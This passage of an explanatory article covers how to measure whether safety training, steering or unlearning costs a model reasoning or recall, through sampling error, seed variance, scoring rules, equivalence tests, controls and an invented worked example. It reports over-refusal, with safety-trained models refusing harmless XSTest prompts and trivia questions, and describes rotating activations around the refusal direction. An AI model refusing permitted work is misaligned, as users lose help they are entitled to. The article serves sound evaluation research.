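Real models don't fit this assumption exactly. A model that can rule out two options will guess correctly half the time, so k overstates its factual recall. A model that often fails to give a readable answer can score below chance, which makes k negative. Asking the same questions without options avoids both problems.

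### How much can 30 problems show?

If a model has a probability p of solving a typical problem, its score on n problems has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 40% on 30 AIME problems has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), or about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for a score of 91.6% on MATH-500.

The uncertainty also affects the shares in the table. The standard error of the loss is about 17 percentage points for AIME, 11 for GPQA and 3 for MATH-500. The results therefore can't show whether the loss was larger on GPQA or AIME, and the gap between GPQA and MATH-500 is only about twice its standard error.

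Comparing the two versions problem by problem shows more clearly whether there was any loss. The model solved 12 AIME problems before training and 4 afterwards. If it failed eight that it had solved before and solved no new ones, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If it failed ten and solved two new ones, the figure is about 4%. Either way, the AIME results are reasonable evidence of a loss but give a poor estimate of its size.

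A model can get a problem right in one test and wrong in the next even when nobody has changed the model. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, tested Qwen3-8B twice on 200 MATH-500 problems, always taking the most probable next token. With no training in between, the model missed nine problems it had solved the first time and solved six it had missed. Most of these changes came from how servers batch requests. In a separate comparison, sending requests one at a time cut changed results from 16 to 4. When the team instead drew 128 answers per problem and compared success rates, only one problem changed from solved to unsolved.

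Sampling more answers per problem reduces the random error in each result, but it doesn't make 30 problems representative of mathematics. The report AI 800-3 (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A claim that safety training harms multi-step reasoning is about the wider population, so testing it requires more problems as well as more answers per problem.

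Training results can also vary with the random seed, which determines choices such as the order of the examples. One form of self-training that Xu, Yan and colleagues studied changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety scores vary with the seed even when the data and settings stay the same. A safety tax measured in one training run may therefore not appear in another.

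### Right answers in the wrong form

A model may have to produce only one token to answer an MMLU question, while on GSM8K it usually has to write a final answer that the scoring program can find. A modification that changes how the model writes can therefore lower only its GSM8K score, even if factual recall and multi-step reasoning are both unharmed.

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotate activations within a fixed plane that contains the refusal direction. The rotation preserves the length of the part of the activation in that plane and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the part in the plane is (3, 4), rotating it to 90 degrees gives (0, 5). They steered models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in 10-degree steps around the full circle, and tested them on 100-question versions of GSM8K, MMLU and four other benchmarks.

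Scores mostly held up, but Qwen2.5-3B did worse on all the benchmarks at steering angles between 160 and 280 degrees. On GSM8K it often found the correct answer but wrote it in a form the strict scoring rule rejected, so it scored much lower under that rule than under a more flexible one. The drop on the other benchmarks suggests that the steering also did some damage to the model's abilities.

Flexible scoring causes different errors. The version that Vu and Nguyen used takes the last number in the output as the answer, so it would extract 2 from "Natalia sold 72 clips in 2 months" and mark the response wrong, although 72 is correct. Evaluators can report both scores and read a sample of the outputs that the two rules score differently.

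### Showing that an ability survived

Yuan designed an experiment to guard against noise and scoring errors. The experiment is a useful example of how to test a modified model, but it isn't evidence about safety training because it used preference training on financial documents, with no safety data. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a LoRA adapter and DPO, plus a term that kept the preferred answers probable, and repeated the training with eight seeds.

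The tests had 160 questions for each of three tasks. In extraction, the model had to find the company, section and date in a passage. In the tool-call task, it had to write a structured command for a search program. In routing, it had to assign one of five labels to a query.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 |
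| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Yuan wanted to know which abilities the training had preserved, and an ordinary significance test can't show that. It assumes nothing changed and checks whether the data contradict that assumption, which results from a small, noisy benchmark rarely do. For example, SafeChain training lowered s1.1-32B's AIME score from 40% to 30%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a 34-point loss to a 14-point gain. A researcher could therefore truthfully report "no significant difference" even if the model had lost most of its ability.

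Even large studies can miss small changes. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after training on 4,848 question-model pairs and found a significant change in only 32 of them. According to the paper, the other comparisons don't prove that the two versions perform equally, because 32 attempts per version may not reveal a small difference.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the score changed by at least some margin. Yuan set the margin at 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions, before running the main experiment. An ability counts as having survived only if the data rule out both a loss and a gain of 5 points or more. With a 5% error rate for each, this is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely between −5 and +5.

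For extraction, the changes across the eight seeds had a standard deviation of 2.28. The interval therefore extends on each side of the average by

1.895 × 2.28 / √8 = 1.53

where 1.895 is the standard multiplier for eight runs. The result, −0.55 ± 1.53, lies well inside the margin.

The tool-call result is less clear. The average loss was only 3.52 points, but the interval over questions extends to a loss of 5.31, so Yuan couldn't rule out a loss larger than the margin. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss was probably real. Five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 answers that changed from right to wrong, and a different set of questions could therefore have given quite a different average.

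In routing, the loss ranged from 17 to 45 points depending on the seed, so a single training run could have produced either figure.

Scoring mattered just as much. Partway through training, extraction accuracy seemed to collapse to 0.616 under a strict comparison with the expected text, but the model had mostly changed how it wrote section names, for example "1" instead of "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 0.988.

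For routing, Yuan also counted invalid outputs (those that weren't one of the five labels) separately from wrong labels. At the same point in training, 19.6% of outputs were invalid and 21.7% gave the wrong label. By the end, 10.6% were invalid and 25.8% gave the wrong label. The score rose from 58.7% to 63.6% over that period because invalid outputs fell by more than wrong labels rose.

A margin in points isn't ideal for comparing reasoning with recall, since 5 points is a sixteenth of a score of 80 and half of a score of 10. A margin for the relative loss treats the two abilities more equally. It should also be large enough for the experiment to test. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compared LoRA with full training for detecting unsafe prompts, used a margin of 2 points and allowed three verdicts: equivalent, not equivalent, and inconclusive when the interval crosses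 the margin. It gives a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison with n seeds per method would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 / n)

With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as in the paper's pilot runs, three seeds are enough to detect a difference of 3.9 points, but detecting a difference of 1.7 points takes 15 seeds.

### What official guidance covers

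Official guidance mostly treats tests of a model's abilities separately from tests of its safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Japan, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers automated tests of ability in *Best Practice* (2026). The document recommends calculating in advance how many questions a test needs, running several attempts per question and reporting the uncertainty. It also advises evaluators to read transcripts, which can reveal misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals, and to record whether a model's safeguards are on or off. It does not cover testing the safeguards themselves.

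NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) covers safeguards against misuse, and the institute's related work estimates how much safeguards slow down bad actors. A developer who wants to know how much a safeguard reduces a model's abilities has to combine the two kinds of guidance.

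The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score all models in the same way, but to consider different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out what each can do. After a safety modification, it is useful to test the model with both the old prompts and the best prompts for the modified model. The first test shows what existing users will lose, and the second shows how much ability remains. Evaluators should develop the new prompts on questions that they leave out of the final test.

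The safety score needs the same care, because a loss of ability can distort it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions answered many harmful requests with a single character. An automatic judge classed many of these replies as unsafe, although they reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. The judge in Wang's unlearning experiments could make the opposite mistake by counting a string of random words as successful forgetting.

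Small safety tests are as unreliable as small mathematics tests. When Xu, Yan and colleagues tested with 10 harmful prompts, refusals appeared to fall by 10 points, but the fall disappeared when they used 50 prompts.

### Choosing the questions

A fair comparison uses questions that differ almost only in the ability they require. The questions in each set below are about radioactive decay and need a short, free-form answer.

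| Question | What it requires |
|---|---|
| What is the half-life of iodine-131? | One fact |
| A substance has a half-life of 8 days. How much of 80 grams is left after 8 days? | One halving |
| How much is left after 24 days? | Three halvings |
| How much is left after 40 days? | Five halvings |
| How much of 80 grams of iodine-131 is left after 24 days? | The fact and three halvings |

If a model does worse only on the first and last questions, it has probably lost the fact or become unwilling to give it. If it does worse only on the middle three, and the loss grows with the number of halvings, accumulating errors would be a good explanation. An equal loss at every length would suggest another cause, such as damage to the mechanism for halving numbers.

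Evaluators should also ask each question in multiple-choice form. A model that picks the right half-life from four options but doesn't give it in a written answer may still have retained the fact. Testing both reasoning and recall in both formats separates the effect of the format from the effect of the ability. Comparing GSM8K with MMLU can't do this, because GSM8K requires written answers and MMLU is multiple-choice.

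Evaluators can test inference separately from calculation by asking the model to set up a problem as an expression, such as 80 × ½ × ½ × ½, without working it out. In a separate prompt, they can give the model that expression to evaluate.

The original model should score about equally well on the recall and reasoning questions, so that both scores have the same room to fall. Evaluators need to select questions using one batch of answers and measure the starting score with another. If they keep only questions the model answered correctly once, some of those answers will have been lucky, and the score will drop on the next test even if the model hasn't changed.

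### Sorting the answers

Each output should go into one of five groups: correct, wrong, refused, cut off at the length limit, or without a readable answer. The overall score still matters, because a refusal doesn't help the user, but the groups show what went wrong and therefore which remedy to try.

Safety training can make a model refuse many harmless prompts. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. It refused 36.4% after training on STAR-1 and 41.2% after SafePATH, another safety method. Evaluators should also count refusals on the ability tests, where the rates may be much lower.

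A limit on answer length can reverse the ranking of training methods. Xu, Yan and colleagues trained a model on longer solutions written by a stronger model, and the share of answers cut off by the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. As a result, the method that improved the model most appeared to destroy the most ability. Rerunning the cut-off answers with a higher limit shows how many would have been correct.

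Averages can also hide losses within a test. In another of their experiments, the model's average accuracy rose by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems that it could solve only some of the time, but it stopped reliably solving 106 problems that it had solved before. When they retested a model without training it, that number was typically 8. A steady GSM8K average could also hide damage to one kind of problem, as Pollanen suspected when a GSM8K score rose and a logic score fell.

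### Controls

Developers need a control modification of the same size, without the safety content, to tell whether a drop in scores comes from the safety content or from changing the model at all. Retesting the unmodified model shows only how much scores vary by chance.

For refusal training, the control could use the same number of harmless requests, paired with ordinary answers of the same length as the refusals and by the same writer. The learning rate and number of steps should also match. Equal settings don't guarantee equal changes, so developers should check that the weights and the model's outputs on unrelated text changed by about the same amount in both cases. For unlearning, the control could remove a harmless topic instead of a dangerous one.

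A test of steering could use a random direction as a control. Vu and Nguyen found that rotating activations in a random plane had little or no effect on refusals in five of six models. Running GSM8K and TriviaQA with the same random rotation would show whether the side effects on reasoning and recall also depend on the plane.

If the control harms reasoning as much as the safety modification does, the loss isn't specific to safety. This is plausible, because training on ordinary chat answers has also lowered mathematics scores.

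A short recovery run can then help show whether an ability is gone or suppressed. In this run, developers train a copy of the modified model on the original model's general answers, which should exclude mathematics and the subjects of the recall test. Developers should repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the run may undo the modification. A slow or partial recovery is hard to interpret, since the run may have been too short.

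### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, using five random seeds. The tests are four-step word problems and trivia questions, and the model gives several free-form answers to each. The table shows the average results per 1,000 outputs. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Output | Word problems, before | Word problems, after | Trivia, before | Trivia, after |
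|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the expected form | 800 | 560 | 600 | 480 |
| Correct, in another form | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 200 | 180 | 400 | 320 |
| Refused | 0 | 40 | 0 | 200 |
| Cut off | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A strict scoring program accepts only answers in the expected form. By that measure, the model's score fell 30% on word problems and 20% on trivia, so the training seems to have harmed reasoning more than recall.

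Accepting correct answers in other forms raises the word-problem total from 560 to 680. The developer then reruns the 100 problems whose answers were cut off, with twice the length limit, and gets 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. This brings the total to 740, a loss of 7.5%. The loss on trivia is still 20%, which is now the larger of the two.

Next, the developer looks only at the questions that the model tried to answer:

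word problems: 740 / 960 = 77.1%, down from 80%

trivia: 480 / 800 = 60%, unchanged

The original model had correctly answered 80% of the word problems and 60% of the trivia questions that the modified model refused, the same as its overall scores. The modified model therefore did not refuse mainly hard questions, which would have made this comparison misleading. The loss on trivia comes from refusals, while accuracy on attempted word problems fell by 3.6% of its original value.

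To see whether that gap is more than noise, the developer subtracts the trivia loss from the word-problem loss for each seed. The differences are 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6 percentage points, with an average of 3.6 and a 90% interval from 1.9 to 5.3. Resampling the questions gives a wider interval, from 1.0 to 6.2. Both intervals exclude zero, so reasoning probably declined more than recall among attempted questions. Both also extend past the 5-point margin the developer chose in advance, so the developer can't call the gap negligible.

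The control model, trained on harmless answers, lost 3.2% on attempted word problems and nothing on trivia. After a short recovery run, the safety-trained model's accuracy on word problems returned to 79.6%. It still refused 97% of harmful requests, compared with 98% before the run.

The developer concludes that the refusal training harmed users more by making the model refuse one trivia question in five than by slightly reducing its accuracy on multi-step problems. Most of that lost accuracy would probably have resulted from any training of the same size, and the model still had the underlying ability.
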